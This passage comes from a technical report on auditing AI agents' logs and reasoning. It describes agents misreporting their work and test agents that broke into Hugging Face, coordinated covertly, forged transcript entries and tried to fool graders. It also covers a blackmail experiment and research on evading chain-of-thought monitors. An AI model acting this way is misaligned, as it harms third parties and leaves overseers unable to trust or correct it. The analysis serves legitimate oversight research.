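The auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with an independent record. An entry that appears only in the independent record points to an omission from the log, and the agent may have invented any entry that appears only in its log.

Dai and colleagues tested this by keeping a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It stored every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They fixed the rules for comparison before starting new runs, then altered copies of 66 records from those runs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

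Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, the best of three language models flagged 49% as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The comparison had a weakness at first. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The comparison caught every entry written in new words but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. After a one-line change to the rules, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

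The second record must also be independent of the first. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) describes a similar test with simple accounting tasks. Researchers deleted tool calls from an agent's log, then compared the log with a record from the dispatcher, the component that runs the tools. The comparison found every deletion, but it would miss any call absent from both records and any action that bypassed the dispatcher.

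### Why a belief has no gateway

An email that an agent sends passes through a gateway, and a program it runs leaves traces in the operating system, but a belief leaves no such trace unless the agent writes it down. If it does, a ledger like Dai and colleagues' shows when the model wrote the sentence and what evidence the harness had sent it. The auditor can then check whether the sentence is true. But no outside party can observe whether the agent acted on the belief. Inferring this from the log depends on how faithful the model's written reasoning is, which incident investigators have had to judge for themselves.

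One of Dai and colleagues' experiments shows why the ledger has to include more than the model's messages. They changed the result of a failing software test to "passed" before the harness showed it to the model or saved it. A model that then stated that the tests had passed would have a false belief that was consistent with its evidence. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false result, but the operating system's record of how the test process had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

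The argument from two histories also applies to unstated beliefs. Suppose the law firm's agent notices that the contact list is out of date but emails Ms Ortiz anyway. In another run, it sends the same email without noticing the problem. If it writes nothing about the list in either run, the two logs are the same, and here no gateway can supply the missing entry.

### Plans, actions and reports in real sessions

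Plans are easier to check, because an auditor can compare them with the tool calls that followed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for the 2,646 sessions in which they could recover both. They sorted planned steps and tool calls into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and counted how many planned steps had a matching tool call. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

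An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan. A coding agent that plans to change a file, for example, may open it and find that it needs no change. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later had to correct its code. But the categories are so broad that an agent would count as having followed its plan if it planned to edit one file and edited another.

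The agents' final reports are much less informative than the logs. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, reports referred to about one action in eleven. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

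The reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it (rank correlation 0.55). An auditor who relied on the reports would therefore be most likely to think the agent had followed its plan in the sessions where it had not.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how many of the reports' claims were false. They asked a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but in a sample of 99 the model accepted 67% while the human check accepted 36%. They chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, so the human figure isn't an estimate for all sessions either.

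### Recording beliefs so that an auditor can use them

The agent should write its belief and plan before it acts. A report written afterwards can shift to fit the plan, and the agent may also revise its account once it knows the result. The agent software described in *L3M* (2026) saves each record to the log before starting the action that the record authorises, so a crash halfway through still leaves evidence of what the agent was about to do. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends entries before and after each action and after any error, with links to the user's request and the agent's reasoning. But in its sample code, the entry written before an action contains only the time, session, function name and stage.

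Anchoring can prove that a belief was in the log before the result was known, but only if the recorder anchors the entry before the action starts. If it waits until the batch is full, auditors still have to trust the recorder for the order of the belief and the action within the batch. Anchoring every entry separately would be slow and expensive, so it is best kept for entries that precede actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

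The log should also link each belief to the evidence behind it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores fingerprints of the documents an agent retrieved, so an auditor can confirm that a document is the one the agent received. In an older system for sharing private data, described in Cederquist, Corin and colleagues' *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, an agent can log an action together with the conditions that permitted it and have its environment certify those conditions at that moment. For example, an entry for buying a beer could include a certified statement, based on a driving licence, that the buyer was over 21. The entry could also list obligations, such as a promise to pay within a day, which an auditor could later compare with the log of payments. Certification provides outside confirmation of some beliefs, but only where somebody is in a position to certify the fact.

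Finally, the agent should record a change of mind as a new entry and leave the old one in place. *L3M* does this with a *rewind*, which removes earlier entries from what the model sees but keeps them in the log, along with the rewind itself. A revised belief or plan should name the entry it replaces and the evidence that prompted the change. If the law firm's agent learns at 10:01 that Ms Ortiz has left the case and cancels the email, the auditor can then see that it dropped the step for a good reason and didn't forget it.

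## Incident investigations that relied on agents' written reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had stored the agents' chains of thought, so investigators could read their reasoning about their task, its limits and why they joined the attack. The investigators then had to decide how far to trust what the agents had written.

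OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own technical report on the same day.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each one had to attack a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions ruled out any other route, but many tasks were impossible by the permitted one. The test's developers put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages,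 and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on Sol.

### Which records the investigators had

METR worked from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

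OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR and OpenAI checked this set against the message board and found that it held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run from those dates that mentioned the board's address, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The second search was better because it did not depend on anyone's idea of what an attacker's transcript would look like.

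To measure how complete the new set of transcripts was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It traced 93 to the exact action and attributed six more to an agent in the set. METR concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. METR could make this estimate only because the message board was a separate record from the transcripts.

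The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An auditor could still see whether a belief came before an action within one transcript. But METR had to estimate times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock to find out which of two agents had an idea first. These estimates were usually accurate to within seconds or minutes, but could be hours off where clock readings were sparse.

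### Reading more text than people can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model processes. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

METR ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. For every stretch of transcript, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote conclusions. The researchers checked selected passages themselves, but they often had to accept Sol's account because a passage made little sense without its context and Sol's own analysis was well over a thousand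 pages long.

Sol made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious submission a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first summary had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Some of the attackers had been copies of the same model, and although METR found no sign that Sol had lied, it could not rule it out.

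### What the agents wrote about their limits

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, but it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

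A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). In the whole set, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so.

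These agents correctly understood what they were permitted to do, and the attack went against that understanding. But they were wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit it, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and looked for ways to hide the evidence. OpenAI ran no such check, and any of the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

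The agents took their false belief from the published paper on ExploitGym, so it followed from their evidence. The belief also explains why hundreds of agents that already held the answers attacked another company. An investigator who had only the actions would see no obvious gain from the attack.

### How METR inferred the motive

METR took 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining, and had Sol tag the reasons each agent gave in its chain of thought. An agent could give more than one reason.

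| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol also tagged each agent with a main motive. For about 60% of agents, this was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. METR thought these two motives were often hard to separate, because a record of another agent's run might be useful for either. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail.

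METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as a familiar kind of cheating, in which models tried to find or steal the solutions to their tasks.

The agents' situation supports METR's view. They could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have added little. Most of their work on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was aimed at fooling the evaluation. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. It seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. However, 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or other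 runs, so OpenAI's description can't be ruled out.

Another weakness of the table is that it includes only agents that joined. If the agents that stayed out were just as curious about the scorer, curiosity would not explain who joined. Few agents stayed out to allow a comparison, since over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board took part.

METR also could not test its conclusion by experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. The obvious test would have been to tell the model that nobody would check its transcript and see whether it still attacked.

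### Agents that altered their own records

At least 20% of the agents in METR's set showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test of this method, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and believed that its search had missed some. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out a more skilful forgery, which would be harder to find.

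The agents do not seem to have manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer. METR searched for plans to do so and found none. It was not sure why, since a scorer that could read the whole transcript would also see the reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their chains of thought, so these agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them.

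If so, the investigators could in this respect trust the agents' reasoning more than the record of their actions, which is the reverse of the usual case. However, the agents may have been frank only because they did not expect anyone to read their reasoning, and an agent that expects a reader might write something else.

OpenAI also found the models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. But it found those attempts partly by reviewing chains of thought, so it was more likely to notice attempts that a model had written about. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use a different log.

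METR's evidence about deception of humans is even weaker. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and most of it was about hiding from Hugging Face. The lack of such reasoning might mean that the agents were not trying to deceive anyone but the scorer, that they did not write such reasoning down, or that Sol failed to report it.

The published report also does not reproduce all the evidence that METR saw. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought for intellectual property reasons. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others in the published version. In places, METR was unsure what an agent had meant. The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, and did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the training that had produced the behaviour.

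### Anthropic's models and the missing boundary

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a hacking test much like ExploitGym's, in an environment that Irregular, an outside partner, had built. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

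According to SecurityWeek, the models were told during the exercises that they had no internet access. A model that believes this has good reason to assume that any machine it can reach is part of the exercise and a permitted target. That assumption was false, but the people who set up the test had supplied the evidence for it.

That establishes what the models had been told, but not what they believed once they had reached the real systems. Three models given the same instruction could differ in this. A model that wrote that the target was simulated, and never saw anything to suggest otherwise, was misled. One that saw a real company's name and customer data, but wrote that the exercise was very realistic, failed to update its belief. One that wrote that the company was real and carried on acted knowingly. To distinguish these cases, an auditor has to look in each transcript for evidence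 that the target was real, and read what the model wrote after seeing it.

Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents suggests that the false instruction does not excuse everything. The company was most concerned about what SecurityWeek calls the "reckless behavior" of Mythos 5. A reckless agent acts without checking whether it is allowed to, which is a different fault from holding a mistaken belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that test, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, so a false statement that it was offline can't explain them.

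The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August, again because of an outside request, while preparing material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system.

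### Sorting runs by what the model wrote

An earlier experiment seems to measure how much it matters whether a model believes its situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at an invented company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It could then blackmail him.

For this part of the experiment, the researchers told the model to consider in its reasoning whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Another Claude model then sorted the runs by what the first model had concluded. The first model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

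The figures don't establish that believing the situation was real made the model more likely to blackmail. They are consistent with that, but also with the belief having no effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of 2,000 runs happen to involve careful reasoning and half hasty reasoning.

| Type of run | Wrote "real" | Wrote "test" | Blackmail rate, whatever it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
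| Careful (1,000 runs) | 100 | 900 | 4% |
| Hasty (1,000 runs) | 950 | 50 | 60% |

Of the 1,050 runs that wrote "real", 4 + 570 = 574 (54.7%) resulted in blackmail, compared with 36 + 30 = 66 (6.9%) of the 950 that wrote "test". These rates are very close to those Anthropic reported. But within each row, what the model wrote about its situation makes no difference to what it does. The overall gap arises because careful runs both notice the signs of a test and avoid blackmail.

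Lynch and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A model that examines its situation closely may be better at both spotting a test and seeing that blackmail is unlikely to work. The inclination towards blackmail could also come first and make the model more likely to treat the scenario as real. And the model's action might depend on an internal estimate that differs from what it writes about its situation.

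To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the stated belief and leave everything else the same. They could stop a run just after the model states its conclusion, replace "real" with "test", and let it continue. If they did this to a random half of the runs, careful and hasty runs would be evenly divided between the two halves, so differences in care could not explain a lower blackmail rate in the edited half. A lower rate would still show only that the written sentence has an effect, not that the model would have held that belief without the edit.

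### A test of whether models mention what influenced them

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, ran a similar controlled experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added something to the question that would influence the model's answer, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the addition, so they did not need to know what the model believed.

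The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions both with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a recommendation from a Stanford professor, an answer contained in data attached to the question, and a claim that someone had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. Suppose a model answers B to the plain question, but D when the hint points to D. The hint probably caused the change. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentioned using the hint.

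The basic score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge it / all answers that switch to the hint

Models also change their answers at random, so some switches to the hinted answer have nothing to do with the hint. Chen and colleagues estimated how many from the rate of switches to other answers. For example, a model might first answer B on a question with four options, then see a hint pointing to D. If it switches to D in 30% of cases and to A or C in 6% altogether, it would switch to D by chance in about 3%. That is a tenth of the switches to D, so the hint accounts for the other nine tenths, and a raw score of 22.5% becomes 22.5%/0.9 = 25%.

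On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models had not left it out to save space.

A second experiment is more like the Hugging Face case. Chen and colleagues trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

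These results mainly weaken conclusions drawn from what agents left out of their reasoning. If a model can use a hint three times out of four without mentioning it, METR's failure to find much reasoning about deceiving humans is weak evidence that there was none. The results cast less doubt on what the agents did write. An agent that writes that its attack is out of scope has probably recognized that fact, since nothing in its task required it to say so. Its stated reason for going ahead is less reliable, because a model can settle on an action before writing a reason for it.

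### When a model has to think in writing

This pessimism is less warranted for tasks that need many steps. A model can use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything because the hint takes almost no working out. But a language model does only a limited amount of computation per token, so when a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it leaves out a step it needs, it will usually fail.

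In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments in which models had concealed an influence on their answers, but made the hidden behaviour hard enough to need written reasoning. The models then revealed that behaviour in their chains of thought. They could learn to disguise their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

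In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents worked for days, coordinated with hundreds of others and changed their plans as they learned more. Their chains of thought included their theories about the scorer, the risks of each experiment and their reasons for abandoning one approach for another. These agents had to plan their cheating, whereas the models trained by Chen and colleagues cheated in a single step and almost never mentioned it.

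On a long task, a model has to write down what it needs for its work, such as which methods have failed, so an auditor can expect to find a plan. It doesn't have to record why it wants to succeed or whether it thinks it has permission. An auditor can therefore be more confident that the agents were trying to learn about the scorer, which they had to reason about, than that they really wanted to help their peers.

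The text also has to remain readable. The agents often reasoned in clipped phrases, some of which METR could not understand. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating but still rewards successful cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Readable text also does not help if nobody reads it in time. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

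After the incident, OpenAI plans to monitor chains of thought more, but it has also said that the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. METR's investigation depended on agents that wrote openly about their plans, so investigators of an incident involving Astra might find less evidence in its reasoning.

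## Measuring whether a language model acts on its beliefs

METR had to judge the Hugging Face agents by what they wrote, and could not run the research model again to test its conclusions. Researchers who design their own task can make it simple enough that they know the true state and the best move at every step. They can then estimate what a model believes, work out which action that belief supports, and measure how far the model's choice falls short of that action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes an attempt to do this in a small maze.

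### A maze with a key and a locked door

The maze is a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text characters. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent first has to collect a key, which it does automatically on entering the key's cell. If it walks into a wall or the locked door, it stays where it is. A state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states.

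At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and states whether the agent has the key, but includes no earlier moves. Since the whole grid is visible, a false belief about the maze means that the model has misread the grid. The model writes its reasoning and then chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, containing 3,194 decisions in total. At each step, they also made the model choose a move before writing any reasoning.

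To estimate the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained three probes on its activations, one each for its position, the key and the door. They trained one set of probes at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the reasoning, just before the action. Combining the outputs of the three probes in a set gives a probability for every possible state. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest, so that a probe could not score well by memorising states.

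They also needed to know what each outcome was worth to the agent. The door robot's designers set its costs, but nobody had set any for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers therefore used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. It assigns a value to every state and assumes that the agent tends to move to the most valuable state within reach:

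P(a | s) = exp(V(s, a)) / [sum of exp(V(s, a′)) over all four actions a′]

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and V(s, a) is the value of the state that action leads to. If going up is worth 1 more than going left, the formula makes going up about 2.7 times as likely as going left. The researchers fitted one set of values to the choices made before reasoning and another to those made after it, each time finding the values that make the agent's actual choices most probable.

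### Splitting regret into two parts

An action's *expected regret* is the value the agent loses, on average over the states it considers possible, by not taking the best action for each state. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the agent doesn't know which state it is in. The researchers separate the two parts:

- expected regret = R + I
- R = (expected value of the best single action) − (expected value of the action taken)
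- I = (expected value of choosing after learning the true state) − (expected value of the best single action)

All expected values use the agent's estimated belief. R is the belief–action gap, and I is the value of knowing the true state. The expected value of the best single action appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels when we add R and I.

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that a door is open. Going through is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. Fetching the key first is worth 0.6 either way.

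| Choice | Door open (0.8) | Door locked (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fetch the key | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Learn the state, then choose | 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

If the agent fetches the key, its expected regret is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Of this, R is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which the agent could have avoided by going through the door. The rest is I, which is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12.

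An agent that chooses the door has an R of 0 and an expected regret of 0.12. The door will be locked one time in five, but an auditor can't fault the decision given the agent's belief. The agent can do better only by finding out more first, and I is the most it should give up to do so.

### What changed after reasoning

The table gives the averages before and after the model wrote its reasoning. Uncertainty is the entropy of the decoded belief, which is zero when the belief is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more states. The last two columns cover only states that were not in the probes' training data.

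| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Uncertainty | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

These values determine how often the agent should choose each action, and are not points in the game. By the formula for P(a | s), if one action is worth 0.467 more than another in a known state, the agent should choose it about 1.6 times as often. If it is worth 0.268 more, the ratio is about 1.3.

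After reasoning, the agent's actions matched its decoded beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model act more consistently without giving it a clearer picture of the maze. If that is right, a developer trying to reduce this agent's mistakes would gain little by helping it read the map, and should work on how it uses the map to choose a move.

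### How much of the gap is measurement error

That conclusion depends on two rough estimates. On unseen states, the position probe identified the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Random guessing among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6% of the time, so the probe had detected some information about position. Its top prediction was nearly always within one cell of the truth before reasoning, but only 60.8% of the time after it. The accuracy of the key and door probes fell from 100% to just under 90%.

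The later probes use the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the model is about to output its move and may no longer use its coordinates. Its position could still be encoded at an earlier token, so the model may not have lost this information.

A less certain probe can also make R fall even if the agent has not changed. In the door example, suppose the agent still believes with probability 0.8 that the door is open and still fetches the key, but the probe now gives 0.7. Going through the door now has an expected value of 0.70, so R drops from 0.20 to 0.10. Choosing after learning whether the door is open is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so I rises from 0.12 to 0.18. Expected regret falls slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28.

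In the maze, too, R fell sharply, I rose and regret fell slightly. Spreading a belief over more states tends to bring the actions' expected values closer together, so choosing the wrong action loses less. The results on unseen states also fit this explanation, since the decoded beliefs were less certain there and R was smaller than over all decisions. On the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both times, R still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, but uncertainty rose there as well, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

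The estimated values are no more reliable. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. When the value model mispredicts a choice, the agent can appear to have acted against its own values. The values fitted the choices made after reasoning better, which may explain some of the fall in R. The researchers caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the choices before reasoning were heavily skewed towards some moves.

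In a control experiment in a different maze, with four rooms, the researchers fitted values to the choices of a perfect planner instead of the agent's own. Accuracy on held-out choices rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations contained enough information to rank the moves correctly. The agent may have failed to use that information, which would be a real belief–action gap. Or it may have pursued a goal that a single value per state can't capture, in which case R partly measures the limits of the method.

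Researchers could find out how much of R is error by simulating an agent that always takes the best action under a known belief, then estimating its beliefs and values the same way. The agent's true gap is zero, so any gap they measured would be error. For now, R is better for comparing large groups of decisions than for judging a single one.

### When the choice settles

The study's evidence about when the model settles on an action doesn't depend on the probes or the estimated values. For 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose immediately. The action it would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. On average, the preferred action changed six times before it settled. In the median decision, it settled 49% of the way through, with about 500 tokens of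 reasoning left.

In 753 of these decisions, the text also contains a sentence in which the model commits to the final action. In all but one of them, the preferred action had already settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. An auditor who treats the sentence as the moment of decision will therefore usually place the decision too late.

The figure depends partly on the definition of a commitment. A sentence counted only if no later sentence mentioned a different action, so an agent that stated its choice early and then double-checked an alternative would be recorded as committing late. The text usually named a possible move well before the choice settled, and only 37% of choices settled before the text had mentioned any move.

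The researchers also tested whether the agent changed its choice because it had corrected a belief. At each point in 46 decisions, they asked the model six questions in separate runs: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Beliefs obtained this way are called *elicited reports*. The preferred action changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of these cases. When the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers often stayed correct.

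This suggests that false beliefs about the agent's immediate surroundings did not cause most of the changes. But the six questions do not cover the route, and an agent can be right about every wall beside it while wrongly believing that the left corridor leads to the key.

The reports still helped predict mistakes. The researchers tried to predict whether a model that preferred a best move would switch to a worse one within three sentences. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.066 and perfect prediction scores 1, predictions from the model's confidence and recent behaviour scored 0.273. Adding the elicited reports raised the score to 0.334, a modest gain for monitoring an agent while it works.

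### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test whether the model's choice depended more on the map or on the reasoning, the researchers combined the map from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that the reasoning had led to, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for that map.

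The researchers could often change the model's move by adding one sentence, in which the model appeared to check the grid again and decide that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its original move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. At 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

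Editing the activations worked much less well. The researchers edited up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where they could predict from the activations how settled the choice was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all these activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

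The comparison between text and activations isn't quite fair. The transplant replaced all the reasoning up to that point, while the activation edits left the earlier text in place for the model to use. The researchers had also picked the stretch because it showed how settled the choice was, not which move the model preferred. They acknowledge that other edits might work.

The text experiments matter more to an auditor because they show that the reasoning in a log can help cause the action. But the added sentence recommended a move, and the model may have followed it without changing any belief about the maze. A better test of whether the model acts on its beliefs would be to insert a false fact, such as "the door is already open", and see whether the model stops going for the key.

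### Stated probabilities and bets

Few auditors will have access to a model's activations, but anyone who can use a model can ask it for a probability and then for a decision. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, using 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

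The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It obtained each model's probability either by asking for a number or by making the model answer "T" or "F" and calculating how likely it was to produce each letter. A separate prompt gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet.

A model that assigns an event a 30% chance should bet against it when the market probability is 45%, whatever the size of the bet. No model bet on the side that matched its stated belief in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. For most models, betting nothing would have been closer to the best bet under their stated beliefs than the bets they made.

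The models could generally bet sensibly. When Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at the wrong odds, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. The models also mostly chose the same sides in two versions of the Metaculus task with different goals, so they were not betting at random.

A weakness of the test is that the model's belief may have changed between stating a probability and betting. The betting prompt showed the market's probability and told the model to form its own estimate before betting. Pal and colleagues compared the bet with the earlier probability, so they would count a model as inconsistent if its new estimate had crossed the market's figure and it bet accordingly. A smaller move towards the market would not change the bet. For example, a model that went from 30% to 40% when the market was at 45% would still bet against the event.

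The betting prompt may also have influenced the result. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print has one worked example, in which a trader whose estimate is ten points above the market bets on "yes". A model that copied the example would bet on "yes" whatever probability it had given earlier. If the GPT models' stated probabilities were mostly below the market's, this could help explain why they did worse than a coin toss. The prompt for the coin bets had an example for each side, so the coin check could not have revealed this problem.

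Pal and colleagues also tested whether the models updated their beliefs on new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and calculated the probability it assigned to diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and calculated it again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used these to work out what the second probability should have been, as in the door robot's example. The mean squared difference between this figure and the model's actual second probability ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, equivalent to a typical error of 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra information. The models had to answer with a single letter, though, and might do better if they could reason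 first.

### Testing a stated probability without knowing the costs

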